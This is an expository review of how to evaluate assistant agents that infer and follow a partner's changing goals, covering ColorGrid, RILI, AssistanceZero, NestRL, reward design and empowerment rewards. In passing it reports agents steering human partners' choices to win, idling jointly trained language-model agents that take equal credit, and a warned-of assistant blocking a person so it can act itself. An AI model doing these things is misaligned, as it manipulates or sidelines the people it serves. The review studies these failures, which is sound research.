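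Watch-And-Help sets the problem in a simulated home. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) describes how a helper called Bob first watches a demonstration of a task, then helps another agent, Alice, reach the same goal in a different home. *NOPA* (2023) presents a harder version, Online Watch-And-Help, in which the helper has to infer the goal while helping. For example, it might see Alice carry a plate to the table without knowing how many more she wants there or whether she also needs glasses. The goal doesn't change partway through in either version, or in *Smart Help* (2024), another household simulation, which gives its main agent a new task at the start of each round.

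| Environment | Can the helper see the goal? | Can the goal change within an episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked (2019 version) | Yes | No |
| Goal Cycle | No, and neither can the experts | No |
| Coin Game | Each player sees only its own | No |
| Multi-Agent Particle Environments | Each agent sees only its own | No such change described |
| Watch-And-Help | No, but it watches a demonstration first | No |
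| Online Watch-And-Help | No | No |
| *ColorGrid* | Optional | Yes |

These answers differ in places from the comparison table in *ColorGrid*. The table lists Coingrid as having no hidden goals, but according to the paper's text it does have them, and the rules set by Raileanu and colleagues support the text. The table also lists the Multi-Agent Particle Environments as having no hidden goals, although Mordatch and Abbeel state that other agents can't observe an agent's goals.

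The table also classes the particle environments as non-stationary, so correcting the second entry to "yes" would make them match *ColorGrid*, which the table presents as the only environment with both properties. *ColorGrid* still differs from them if only changes to the goal count, as a test of tracking requires. The table counts any change in the core environment over time, including blocks that reappear.

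Goals that change are still rare in newer work. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) assumes that people don't change the task during an interaction and leaves such changes to future research. *ColorGrid* seems to have had little follow-up work, so its users will have few published scores for comparison.

### Changes within an episode or between episodes

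Some preferences change in seconds, and others, such as how someone likes to load a dishwasher, last for months. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) studies the slower kind with a simulated person who puts objects away. The person picks an object, the assistant chooses where it goes, and the person corrects any mistake. Each test lasts 20 episodes, and after the tenth, the person switches to a different random preference without telling the assistant.

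Newman and colleagues compared three assistants. The first is a small linear model that starts with no knowledge of people's preferences. The second is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which learns from a large set of simulated people and is trained further between episodes. The third is their own method, BLR-HAC, which uses a transformer only to choose the starting values of a small linear model and then updates the linear model after every placement.

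The small model amounts to a table of scores, $\hat\theta$, with a row for each object and a column for each place. If the assistant puts object $o$ in place $r$ and the person moves it to place $c$, the update is

$$\hat\theta_{o,r} \leftarrow \hat\theta_{o,r} - \alpha, \qquad \hat\theta_{o,c} \leftarrow \hat\theta_{o,c} + \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the assistant chose correctly, $r$ and $c$ are the same and the two adjustments cancel out. With 25 objects and 25 places, an update takes about 1,250 arithmetic operations, compared with roughly 400 million for the transformer. A robot can therefore learn from each correction without making the person wait.

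All three assistants became less accurate when the preference changed. BLR-HAC's accuracy fell the least in every version of the task, with 5, 10 or 25 objects. With 5 or 10 objects, it then performed about as well as the transformer. With 25, the transformer recovered faster, and Newman and colleagues attribute this to the transformer making better use of the larger amount of data. The small model's structure may also contribute, since a correction to a mug changes only the mug's row, so the assistant has to relearn the plates separately.

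BLR-HAC's smaller drop may partly reflect a quick recovery rather than resistance to the change. The assistant gets no warning of the change, so its first placement afterwards can be right only by luck or because the two preferences happen to agree. But the reported accuracy is averaged over a whole episode, which can hide a recovery within it. BLR-HAC can start to recover partway through episode 11, while the transformer's extra training has to wait until that episode is over.

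Changing the goal between episodes suits tests of assistants that keep learning after deployment, but many episodes also need to begin without a change. Otherwise, the assistant can learn to forget everything at the start of each episode, which will look like tracking the goal. In the test by Newman and colleagues, the goal stays the same in 18 of the 19 transitions between episodes.

### How much change an assistant can follow

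*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) varies the rate of change directly. A robot plays a pursuit game in which a partner hides somewhere on a circle. The robot never sees the partner and learns how close it came only from its reward. Each round lasts ten steps, and the partner moves only between rounds, following one of four rules. Under one rule it always moves clockwise, and under another always anticlockwise. Under the other two, its move depends on whether the robot finished the round outside the circle.

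The partner may also switch to another rule after a round, with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%. These percentages apply to the rule for choosing goals, while the goals themselves can change every round. A robot that knows the rule can predict the next hiding place, unlike the follower in *ColorGrid*, which can only react because nothing predicts the next colour.

Parekh and Losey's method, RILI, uses the last four rounds to work out which rule the partner is using. At rates of 1% and 5%, it scored close to an "oracle", a robot that could see the partner's hiding place. Performance fell as the partner became more erratic, and 20% was the hardest setting, but RILI outperformed the other learning methods at every rate. Each result comes from three training runs in simulation.

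A robot that remembers four rounds should show this decline. Those rounds contain three moves by the partner, and the robot has to predict a fourth. Its evidence is consistent only if the rule stays the same across all four moves, which has probability $(1-p)^3$ when the rule changes at rate $p$.

| Chance of a new rule after each round | Average rounds per rule | Chance that one rule covers all four moves |
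|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 97% |
| 5% | 20 | 86% |
| 10% | 10 | 73% |
| 20% | 5 | 51% |

At 20%, the robot bases about half of its predictions on a mixture of rules, or on a rule the partner has just dropped. A shorter memory would contain fewer outdated moves but would make the rules harder to tell apart.

A rate of change is hard to interpret without knowing how quickly evidence arrives, so it helps to count the clues the follower gets before the goal changes again. In *ColorGrid*, a goal lasts about 48 steps and a leader who heads for the nearest goal block needs about three and a half steps to reach it, which gives roughly 14 clues. In the dishwasher-like task, each preference lasts ten episodes, so the assistant sees 50 placements in the smallest version and 250 in the largest. RILI's partner keeps each rule for between 5 and 100 rounds. These clues aren't equally informative, since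 one block in *ColorGrid* can reveal the whole goal while one correction reveals the place for a single object. Still, a test with only one or two clues per goal measures luck more than tracking, and a test with hundreds may be too easy to distinguish a quick follower from a slow one.

### Changes that the assistant can cause

The evaluator also has to decide whether the follower's behaviour can affect the next goal. RILI is meant to affect it by learning to steer its partner towards goals that suit the robot. Parekh and Losey tested this with 22 people, who played 15,000 rounds of tag against RILI and 15,000 against an earlier method. The robot always started in the upper half of the circle, so people who hid there were easier to reach. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid in the upper half significantly more often against RILI than against the earlier method. RILI also caught them 37%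 more often over the whole study.

That is a success if the robot's goal is to win at tag, but it makes the score an ambiguous measure of tracking. RILI may have caught more people because it predicted them better, because it made them more predictable, or both.

In *ColorGrid*, the follower can't influence the leader's goal, because the goal colour changes at random. The follower can get in the leader's way or take a block the leader was heading for, but it can't make red the goal to take advantage of nearby red blocks. This makes the score easier to interpret, but it leaves out the influence that real assistants have whenever they make a suggestion. An evaluator who wants to include that influence can let the follower's actions alter the probability of each new goal, then replay the same episodes with the influence switched off. The difference in score would show how much the follower gained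 by influencing the leader's goal.

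## Assigning leader and follower roles

The same game can test different abilities, depending on who knows the goal, which agents are still learning, and what plays the human's role. A follower that receives the goal as an input can score well without having to infer it. A follower that trained alongside one partner may also fail with every other partner.

### Who knows the goal

*ColorGrid* has a symmetric setting, in which both agents receive the goal colour, and an asymmetric setting, in which only the leader does. In the symmetric setting, the follower's input changes when the goal does, but the follower still has to find goal blocks, avoid the others and keep out of the leader's way. This setting works as a baseline because a hidden goal can't be the reason a follower fails in it.

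In the asymmetric setting, the follower has to compare successive boards to infer the goal. If the leader is standing where a red block was a step ago, red is probably the goal, and the follower has to remember this until the leader collects something else. This is why *ColorGrid* gives a recurrent layer only to the follower that can't see the goal.

The follower needs very little memory. *ColorGrid* includes a hand-written follower that moves through empty cells until the leader collects a block, then takes the shortest path to a block of the goal colour. It updates its target only when the leader collects another block. This program clearly outscored every follower trained with Independent PPO alongside a frozen leader, so the leader's moves carry enough information, but the trained followers had not learned to use it.

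Laidlaw and colleagues tested how much memory helps AssistanceZero, their Minecraft building assistant. With its memory layers, the assistant built 25.2% of the target house. Without them, its share was −0.6%, meaning it did slightly more damage than good, even though its input marked which player last changed each block.

Memory alone isn't enough, though. An assistant trained with ordinary PPO built 0.0% of the house with memory and 2.2% without it. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO struggled because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on that prediction at the same time, from a single noisy reward. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. Its network uses the history of play to predict which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. It then uses those predictions to search possible sequences of moves and choose an action. With the same simulated person,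 AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO version.

A comparison between a follower that is told the goal and one that isn't should give both the same memory and the same leader. The published *ColorGrid* scores can't be compared this way, so the gap between them doesn't show how much hiding the goal lowers performance. The table of symmetric scores, where both agents know the goal, comes from pairs that trained together. The main asymmetric experiment, where only the leader knows the goal, uses a frozen leader and leaves out two training aids that the best symmetric pairs had.

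### Who is learning

*ColorGrid* trains a leader with Independent PPO and then freezes it. This leader scores about as well as a hand-written one that always takes the shortest path to a goal block. A new follower then trains beside the frozen leader. The leader still sees where the follower is, but only the follower is learning, so any steady rise in the pair's score must come from the follower.

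A follower trained with one frozen leader may learn that leader's habits instead of a general way to infer a leader's goal. A frozen leader also can't learn to make its goal easier to infer. In theory, training both agents together allows this, because each gains when the other understands it.

In *ColorGrid*, joint training instead tended to leave only one agent collecting goal blocks. When one agent learned faster, it took the blocks near its partner, and the slower agent ended up collecting none. The slower agent still shared the points, but it couldn't learn from them which of its own moves were worth repeating.

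To keep the agents apart, *ColorGrid* subtracted points whenever they came within 10 moves of each other, a zone that covers about a fifth of the board. In the paper's description of the method, the penalty applies to the follower, to push it towards blocks that the leader isn't after, but in the description of the results it applies to the leader. This inconsistency matters to anyone repeating the experiment, because penalizing the leader makes room for a slow follower, whereas penalizing the follower gives it one more thing to avoid.

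Either way, the penalty did not fix the collapse. The follower explored while there was no penalty for collecting wrong blocks, then stopped collecting any blocks once training penalized wrong ones.

The pair scored higher when the follower began fully informed than when it started from scratch. In the informed version, both agents first trained for 80 million steps with the goal visible, and the follower then continued in the asymmetric setting with the distance penalty in place. The higher score makes sense if the informed follower had already learned to move and collect, and only had to learn to infer the goal. However, *ColorGrid* gives no scores for this comparison, so the size of the gain is unknown. It also doesn't report whether the follower that started from scratch got 80 million extra steps to compensate, or how the memory layer was added to a network that had trained without one.

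Language models that train together can collapse in a similar way. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied pairs in which one agent plans a solution and the other carries it out. To measure an agent's contribution, they hid one of its steps from the model and recorded how much the next output changed. Both agents' steps mattered before training, but after joint training the second agent often just copied or summarized the plan, and the pair's score on a mathematics test fell from 75.0 to 74.4.

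These agents take turns, so neither can take over the other's work as the fast learner does in the grid game. Zhang and colleagues attribute the idling mainly to a term in the training formula that divides each turn's credit by the number of turns. This term favours short exchanges, and an idle partner makes exchanges shorter. Shared rewards can also lead an agent to idle. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists, among the recurring failures of language-model teams, agents that contribute almost nothing but receive equal credit.

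A joint score can hide all of this, because a competent leader working alone still earns points. An evaluator should therefore count what each agent collects. Laidlaw and colleagues report both the share of the house that the assistant built and the number of actions left to the person. They also warn against rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, because it might learn to stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

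### What stands in for the human

Training an assistant takes far more steps than people could play, so a program usually has to take the human's role. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such programs. In their game, only the human player sees the blueprint of a house. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible blueprints.

Two of the human models maximize reward, one trained with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. Three more imitate recordings of five people over 18 building sessions. The people built alone in half of the sessions and with an experienced player assisting them in the rest. One model learned from the solo sessions, one from the assisted sessions and one from both. The last three models use piKL, which starts from one of the imitation models and searches ahead for moves that earn more reward while staying close to what a person would do.

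| Human model | Prediction error, person alone | Prediction error, person with assistant | House completed alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitation, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| Imitation, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Imitation, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
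| piKL, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

The prediction error is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, an error of 12.23 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 200,000, and an error of 1.98 to about 1 in 7. The reward maximizers therefore predict people very poorly, and they also build too fast. The imitation models predict well but build slowly, probably because their small mistakes accumulate. The piKL models come close to people on both measures.

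Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each human model and tested every assistant with all eight models. Assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models performed worst, and those trained with the piKL models performed best. Laidlaw and colleagues take this as evidence against modelling people as rational, or as rational with some random error.

The cross-test may exaggerate the difference because six of the eight test partners derive from the same 18 sessions. Most test partners therefore resemble the training partner of an assistant that trained with a piKL model, but not that of an assistant that trained with the PPO model.

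In a better test, with real people, sixteen participants each built a house four ways: alone, with an assistant trained on the piKL model that used both sets of sessions, with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with the piKL-trained assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. This is good evidence that a piKL stand-in can produce an assistant that helps people. But nobody played with an assistant trained on the PPO or AlphaZero model, so the ranking of human models is based only on simulation.

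All eight models have another limitation for testing whether an assistant tracks changing preferences. The blueprint never changed during the recorded sessions, so the recordings don't show what people do just after changing their minds. They might pause, demolish their own work or carry on out of habit for a few moves. A piKL leader given a new blueprint could start planning towards it at once, which would probably make the change easier to spot than a person's.

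### Roles that shift

People don't always lead, even when they know what they want. Carroll and colleagues (2019) compared agents playing the cooking game Overcooked. Some had trained with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents, and another had trained with an imitation model of human players. One kitchen is a ring, so cooks walking in opposite directions collide. The agents trained without the human model usually expected movement in one direction for each part of the task, and they kept walking into people until the people gave way.

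The agent that trained with the human model both led and followed. When carrying a plate to a soup, it kept to the shorter path even if a person was in the way. When carrying onions, it tended to adapt to the person's route. Carroll and colleagues call these observations speculative, but the scores are firmer evidence. Across 60 people, each paired with one type of agent, the agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than either alternative. It scored highest in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the better alternative in the other two.

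The advantage was larger in simulation than with people. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the inflexible agents, which the simulated human couldn't do. A team's score can therefore rise because the person has learned to follow the assistant. In one arrangement, the agent trained with the human model also left most of the hard work to its simulated partner, much like the idle agents in jointly trained pairs.

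*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trains agents in stages so that they meet partners who adapt. Two cooks have to settle on one of three salads without talking, and each salad needs an ingredient from both of them. At level 0, each hand-designed cook sticks to one salad. A level-1 cook trains with several of these and can't tell in advance which one it has met, so it learns to wait, committing to a salad after its partner in 85.5% of episodes. A level-2 cook trains with frozen level-1 cooks. Because these partners wait, it learns to go first, and does so in 79.6% of episodes.

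The level-2 cook succeeded in 82% of episodes with adaptive partners it had not encountered before. The same network succeeded in 63% when trained only with level-0 cooks. Five other methods also improved when Biswas and colleagues gave them nested training, one from 35% to 92%, so the training seems to matter more than the network's design.

Agents from nine pairs trained jointly with Independent PPO succeeded every time with their own partners and 18.75% of the time with partners from other pairs. Some pairs had settled on different salads, but even agents that had settled on the same one often failed together, which suggests that each pair had developed habits that other agents couldn't interpret. Freezing each level before training the next makes it harder for such habits to develop. In a study with 25 people, the nested agent delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0%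 for the strongest existing method.

This is strong evidence about coordination but not about assistance, because the person has no private preference among the salads and an agent that goes first does no harm. If the person wanted a particular salad, an assistant that went first would impose its own choice. The level-1 cook, which waits for evidence, is closer to what a follower should be. Biswas and colleagues leave hidden goals to future work.

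An agent can also defer too much. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) argue in *ConventionPlay* that an agent trained only with committed partners becomes a pure follower, which adopts its partner's way of working however poor it is. They add training partners that can adapt to some ways of working but not others, so the agent has to find out what its partner can do and steer it towards the best available option. In a test of tracking, such steering is welcome when it concerns how to divide the work, such as who takes which side of the board, but it's a fault when it changes which colour the pair collects. An evaluator should therefore record the two kinds of steering separately.

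### Leaders who act to be understood

A person may also choose moves partly to show the assistant what they want. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac work this out for their two-shape building task, in which a block at the side suits both shapes and a block on top suits only the second. If a robot starts with a probability $b$ for the first shape and assumes that the person acts as if alone, a block at the side can raise that probability to at most

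$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

This stays below one half whenever $b$ is under 1/3, and the person then cannot get the first shape. If they place a block at the side, the robot adds one on top, and if they place one on top, the robot adds one at the side. Both sequences complete the second shape.

The robot can resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the person considers how it will react. Someone who wants the second shape has a reason to put the block on top, because that rules out the first shape, while a block at the side fits either. If the person puts it at the side anyway, the robot can conclude that they want the first shape. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain after one move, whatever it believed before. Signaling this way doesn't slow the person down, because both placements were equally useful for the second shape.

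Reading moves as signals is risky because the person may not be signalling. Suppose a quarter of people want the first shape and the robot has been given this figure. A robot that reads moves literally will always build the second shape and be right 75% of the time. A robot that reads moves as signals will be right every time with people who signal, but only 62.5% of the time with people who choose at random between equally good blocks, because it treats a block placed at the side by chance as a request for the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac support their method with proofs and calculations for this toy task, which can't show how often real people signal.

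The follower can also draw information out of the leader. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* steers a person towards situations where people with different goals would make different next moves. It inferred goals earlier and more accurately than the baseline strategies. A follower in a grid game could try this even with a leader whose policy is frozen, as long as the leader reacts to the follower's position.

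The difficulty of a test therefore depends partly on how clearly the leader acts. Two followers are comparable only if they face the same leader, and a published result should state whether that leader was trained to communicate or only pursues its goal.

### Matching the roles to the claim

To claim that an assistant infers a changed goal, an evaluator needs to test it as the follower with the goal hidden and again with the goal visible. If the assistant succeeds only when it can see the goal, it probably can't infer it. If it fails in both conditions, the problem may be its movement, rewards or training, so the test doesn't show whether it can infer the goal.

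If the leader is frozen, the evaluator can attribute any gain to the follower, but the result applies only to that leader. Testing the follower with leaders from separate training runs can support a broader claim. Training the leader and follower together tests whether two agents can develop a way of working together, but it doesn't show how the follower would perform with new partners unless the follower is also tested with some.

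When a program plays the human, the result applies to people only as far as they behave like the program. It is sensible to train with one human model, test with models built in other ways, and then bring in real people. Timing a preference change is harder with people, because nobody can observe when a person changes their mind. An experimenter can set the time by giving participants a new blueprint halfway through, but they will then be following an instruction and may switch more cleanly than someone who is still making up their mind.

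## Setting rewards so that tracking pays

Rewards that appear to favour tracking may teach a follower something else. *ColorGrid* tested this by varying only the points for collecting a block of the goal colour. Depending on that value, the follower learned to collect every block, to choose the goal colour often, or to collect nothing.

### Three settings, three habits

A wrong block costs 1 point in all three settings, and a goal block earns 4, 2 or 1. If a follower knows nothing about the goal, any block has a one-in-three chance of being the right colour. With $g$ points for a goal block, a random pick is therefore worth

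$$\tfrac{1}{3}g - \tfrac{2}{3}$$

on average, which comes to +2/3, 0 or −1/3. The exploration cost is what an agent expects to lose by acting before it knows the goal. Here it is a third of a point per block in the harshest setting and nothing in the middle one. In the most generous setting, acting blindly makes a profit.

A follower with some information should collect a block when the expected gain is positive. If it gives the block's colour a probability $p$ of being the goal, that means

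$$pg - (1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1}{1+g}.$$

In each setting, a new follower trained beside a frozen leader, with the goal hidden and only one training run per setting.

| Points for a goal block | Average value of a random pick | Belief needed to collect | What the follower learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +2/3 | 0.2 | To take every block in its path |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | To take the right colour often and wrong ones less often |
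| 1 | −1/3 | 0.5 | To take nothing |

A follower that ignores the leader always has a belief of 1/3. In the first row, this is above the threshold, so taking everything is better than taking nothing. In the last row, it is below the threshold, so taking nothing is better. The first and last followers therefore did as well as they could without watching the leader.

The same arithmetic applies to language models that can answer a question or say "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$, with 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one. A penalty of $1/g$ gives the threshold above. *TIAR* (2026) derives the 0.5 in the last row for models that earn 1 point for a correct answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and get 0 for abstaining.

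### What a watchful follower could have known

The leader's behaviour reveals plenty of information, so a lack of it doesn't justify the follower's inaction in the harshest setting. The calculation that shows this isn't in *ColorGrid* but follows from its rules.

Suppose the leader collects only goal blocks and has just taken a red one, so red is certainly the goal. If the game redraws the goal colour with probability 1/32 at each step, the chance of no redraw in the next $n$ steps is $(31/32)^n$. If there has been a redraw, red still has a one-in-three chance. The follower's belief in red should therefore be

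$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^n.$$

This is 0.82 after 10 steps and 0.57 after 32, and it stays above 0.5 for about 43 steps. The switching rule could also mean that the game redraws the colour with probability 1/48, in which case the value stays above 0.5 for about 65 steps.

A red block taken ten steps after the leader's last one is thus worth 0.64 points on average, even in the harshest setting. The follower would rarely need to rely on information that old, because a competent leader takes a block every three or four steps. The conclusion also holds for an imperfect leader: if only 90% of the leader's blocks are goal blocks, the belief stays above 0.5 for about 38 steps. A follower that watched the leader could have gained points overall, so its inaction is a failure of learning, not a lack of information. The success of the hand-written follower, which copies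 the leader's last colour, supports this conclusion.

Taking every block is also a failure. With 4 points for a goal block, the follower should skip any colour whose probability of being the goal is below 0.2. After the leader takes a red block, blue and green each stay below 0.2 for 28 steps. A follower that tracked the goal would therefore almost always be selective, even when the penalty for a wrong block is relatively small.

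### Why the followers didn't learn to watch

A new follower moves more or less at random, so the blocks it takes have nothing to do with what the leader has just taken. In the harshest setting, each block it takes loses it a third of a point on average, so training makes it less likely to move onto any block. Avoiding blocks is easy to learn because it takes no memory. To learn tracking, the follower has to take a block of the right colour by chance soon after the leader does, often enough for training to connect the two events. *ColorGrid* suggests that this happens too rarely.

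Once the follower has stopped collecting, the rewards give it little incentive to start again. It still receives points for the leader's blocks, but it gets them whatever it does, so they don't favour any of its moves. Ndousse and colleagues describe a more extreme case in which the learner gets no reward at all. Their training method weights each action by the return that followed it, so if every return is zero, training changes nothing, however instructive the expert's behaviour was.

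In the middle setting, random picks average zero reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages collecting in general. That probably gives the follower more time to learn that colour matters. In the generous setting, the follower learns a rewarding behaviour early and keeps it. *ColorGrid* describes this behaviour as a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy don't improve its score, though a very different policy would score higher.

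Cooperative learners can stop attempting a task when the penalty for failing is too high. In a hunting game from *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019), two neighbouring agents earn 10 points by catching a prey together, but an agent that tries alone loses points. When the penalty was high enough, three standard learning methods ended with a score of zero because their agents stopped trying to catch anything.

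Language models can collapse in much the same way. *KARL* (2026) reports that models trained with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 abstain too much early in training and then can't recover. The training method compares several responses to the same question, and if all of them are "I don't know", they all score zero and the model has no difference to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically. Some projects have used the same three rewards successfully, so the collapse isn't inevitable, and the derivation has to account for those successes.

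### Raising the penalty gradually

One remedy is to introduce the penalty for mistakes gradually, which *ColorGrid* calls penalty annealing. Its penalty for a wrong block is zero for the first 4 million training steps, rises steadily to its full value by step 10 million, and stays there for the remaining 70 million.

A goal block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $c$ points, so the follower should collect a block only if it believes the chance that it is a goal block is above $c/(1+c)$. This threshold rises from 0 to 0.5 as $c$ grows from 0 to 1. A random pick earns $(1-2c)/3$ points on average, so collecting blindly stops gaining points when $c$ reaches one half, at about step 7 million. If the follower hasn't learned to tell goal blocks from wrong ones by then, it faces the same losses as before, only later.

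Ndousse and colleagues used a similar schedule to train skilled agents for their tile-visiting game. Agents that faced large penalties from the start tended to visit one tile, which always earns a point, and then avoid the rest. Agents that could try out different orders without penalty never learned to rely on the experts. The penalty has to be present eventually because it makes watching others worthwhile.

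*CURO* (2022) supports this approach in a harder version of the hunting game, where three hunters must act together to catch a prey and a failed attempt carries a 2-point penalty. A method that first practiced on easier tasks, known as a curriculum, learned to hunt, while three related methods without a curriculum learned nothing useful.

### Adding a loss for predicting the goal

The second remedy gives the network something to learn at every step, including those at which it collects nothing. *ColorGrid* adds a small output that assigns a probability $\hat c_i$ to each of the three colours. Training then minimizes

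$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} - \kappa \sum_{i=1}^{3} c_i \log \hat c_i,$$

where $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual training loss, $c_i$ is 1 for the true goal colour and 0 for the others, and $\kappa$ sets how much the prediction matters. Only the term for the true colour counts. A network that gives it a probability of 1/3 incurs a prediction loss of 1.10, and one that gives it 0.93 incurs 0.07.

The paper tested the two remedies separately and together, with each goal block worth 1 point. Scores are net points over 128 steps, measured after 80 million steps of training.

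| | Penalty raised gradually | Full penalty from the start |
|---|---|---|
| With the prediction loss ($\kappa = 0.2$) | 48.8 | −0.7 |
| Without it | 32.8 | −1.0 |

Both agents could see the goal colour in all four cases, so the table shows what helps agents learn to collect blocks, not what helps a follower learn to track a hidden goal. Predicting the goal was also trivial, since the goal colour was one of the agents' inputs and the network only had to preserve it.

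Gradually raising the penalty made a bigger difference than the prediction loss, which added 16 points when combined with the gradual increase and almost nothing otherwise. In the right-hand column, agents that had access to the goal still scored near zero. Since the goal wasn't hidden from them, the penalties incurred while exploring are enough on their own to stop agents from learning.

However, the scores don't prove that both agents were collecting blocks. An agent that reached a goal block every three and a half steps would collect about 37 in 128 steps, so one agent could have earned the 32.8 alone. The paper also describes its metric as the sum of the two agents' rewards, and every block rewards both of them. If the sum counts each block twice, one agent could also have earned the 48.8 alone.

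The prediction loss mattered more on a sparser board, with blocks in 5% of the cells. Without it, the agents stopped collecting as soon as the penalty began to rise, but with it they recovered and learned to take the right colour. Doubling $\kappa$ to 0.4 lowered performance. Again, both agents could see the goal.

With the goal hidden, a follower would have to infer the colour from the leader's moves, and the loss could reward it for doing so even if it never touched a block. But a network can predict the goal correctly while its policy still avoids every block, so the loss doesn't guarantee useful behaviour. A gradual penalty isn't enough by itself either, since the jointly trained pairs with a hidden goal collapsed even though their penalty rose gradually.

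### Where the correct label comes from

The prediction loss uses the true goal as its training label. A game can supply that label at every step because the program sets the goal. Real conversations lack these labels, and people can't reliably add them afterwards because several sequences of preferences can fit the same history, as Li and colleagues point out.

Rewards for language-model assistants often depend on similar labels. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) trains a model to infer a user's preferences as a conversation proceeds. At each turn, the reward depends on whether the inferred preference, compared with the true one, is complete, informative, consistent and free of invented details. The final reward is a weighted sum over the turns, so the model earns more if it infers the preference correctly early as well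 as at the end.

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) goes further and lets the reward change with the preference. Its simulated user wants a mixture of emotional comfort and practical guidance that shifts during the conversation. The simulator supplies the current mixture, which determines how much each kind of improvement counts at that turn. To score a response, the training procedure resets the simulator to the user's state at that turn and continues the conversation from there. This requires a simulated user, because a real person can't return to an earlier emotional state and hear a different reply.

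A developer can avoid the label by predicting something observable. Ndousse and colleagues trained their learners to predict the next view of the board from the current view and the learner's own action. The loss is the average error,

$$J = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t |s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1}|,$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the actual next view and $\hat s_{t+1}$ the predicted one. To predict it well, a learner has to anticipate what the expert will do. Without any added loss, learners failed in every run, even with experts present. With this one, most runs ended with learners that outscored the experts, although some failed completely.

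In the block-collecting game, a follower could predict the colour of the leader's next block and check the prediction a few steps later. A real assistant could similarly predict the user's next choice or correction. Choices and corrections are less exact labels than the user's true goal, because people make mistakes and sometimes act out of habit, but an assistant can collect them without asking anyone to state a preference.

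### Rewards for nearness

*ColorGrid* also tried two rewards based on distance. The first is the penalty meant to keep the agents apart, set at 0.25 in one configuration and 0.5 in another. If the penalty applies at every step, four steps too close together cancel the reward for one goal block at 0.25, and two steps cancel it at 0.5. Agents then have a strong reason to separate, but no extra information about which colour to collect.

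The second reward imitates an electric field. An agent gains a little as it approaches a goal block and loses a little as it approaches a wrong one. Collecting a block counts about ten times as much. This gives the agent frequent feedback rather than rare points, but the follower still performed poorly in the harshest setting.

The reason may be that the field gives the same discouraging feedback more often. Two-thirds of the blocks are the wrong colour, so if the field is equally strong for every colour, a follower that doesn't know the goal loses on average by approaching any block. The follower also can't sense the field during an episode, because rewards aren't among its inputs. More frequent rewards help an agent work out which of its moves mattered, but the follower still has to watch the leader to learn the goal.

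### Paying for the person's freedom of action

Another kind of reward doesn't require inferring the person's goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed rewarding an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment, meaning their ability to control their surroundings. An assistant trained this way doesn't store the person's goal, so it can't act on an outdated one.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures empowerment by how much the person's current action reveals about the future. The reward adds up

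$$I(a^H;\, s^+ \mid s),$$

the mutual information between the person's action $a^H$ and a later state $s^+$, given the current state $s$. Suppose someone on a grid is equally likely to step in any of four directions, and each step leads to a different cell. Their action then carries 2 bits of information about where they will be. If boxes block two of the directions, so that either move leaves them where they are, the figure falls to 1.5 bits. An assistant earns reward by moving the boxes away.

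The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, greater empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of the reward a person can expect. The guarantee applies to the average over all the goals the person might have, so it may not hold for their current goal. The paper also warns that some goals narrow a person's options. Having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, so an assistant that only protected options would treat having a child as a loss.

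Agents trained this way beat the alternatives in three *Overcooked* kitchens with simulated people. In one kitchen they scored 91, while an assistant that inferred the person's reward scored 39. But an assistant that acted at random scored 69 there, so the gap between 91 and 39 reflects a weak baseline more than a weakness of inference in general.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to programming assistants. The method takes existing code and uses a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation is. It then trains the assistant to write the longest stretch that remains predictable enough and stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer.

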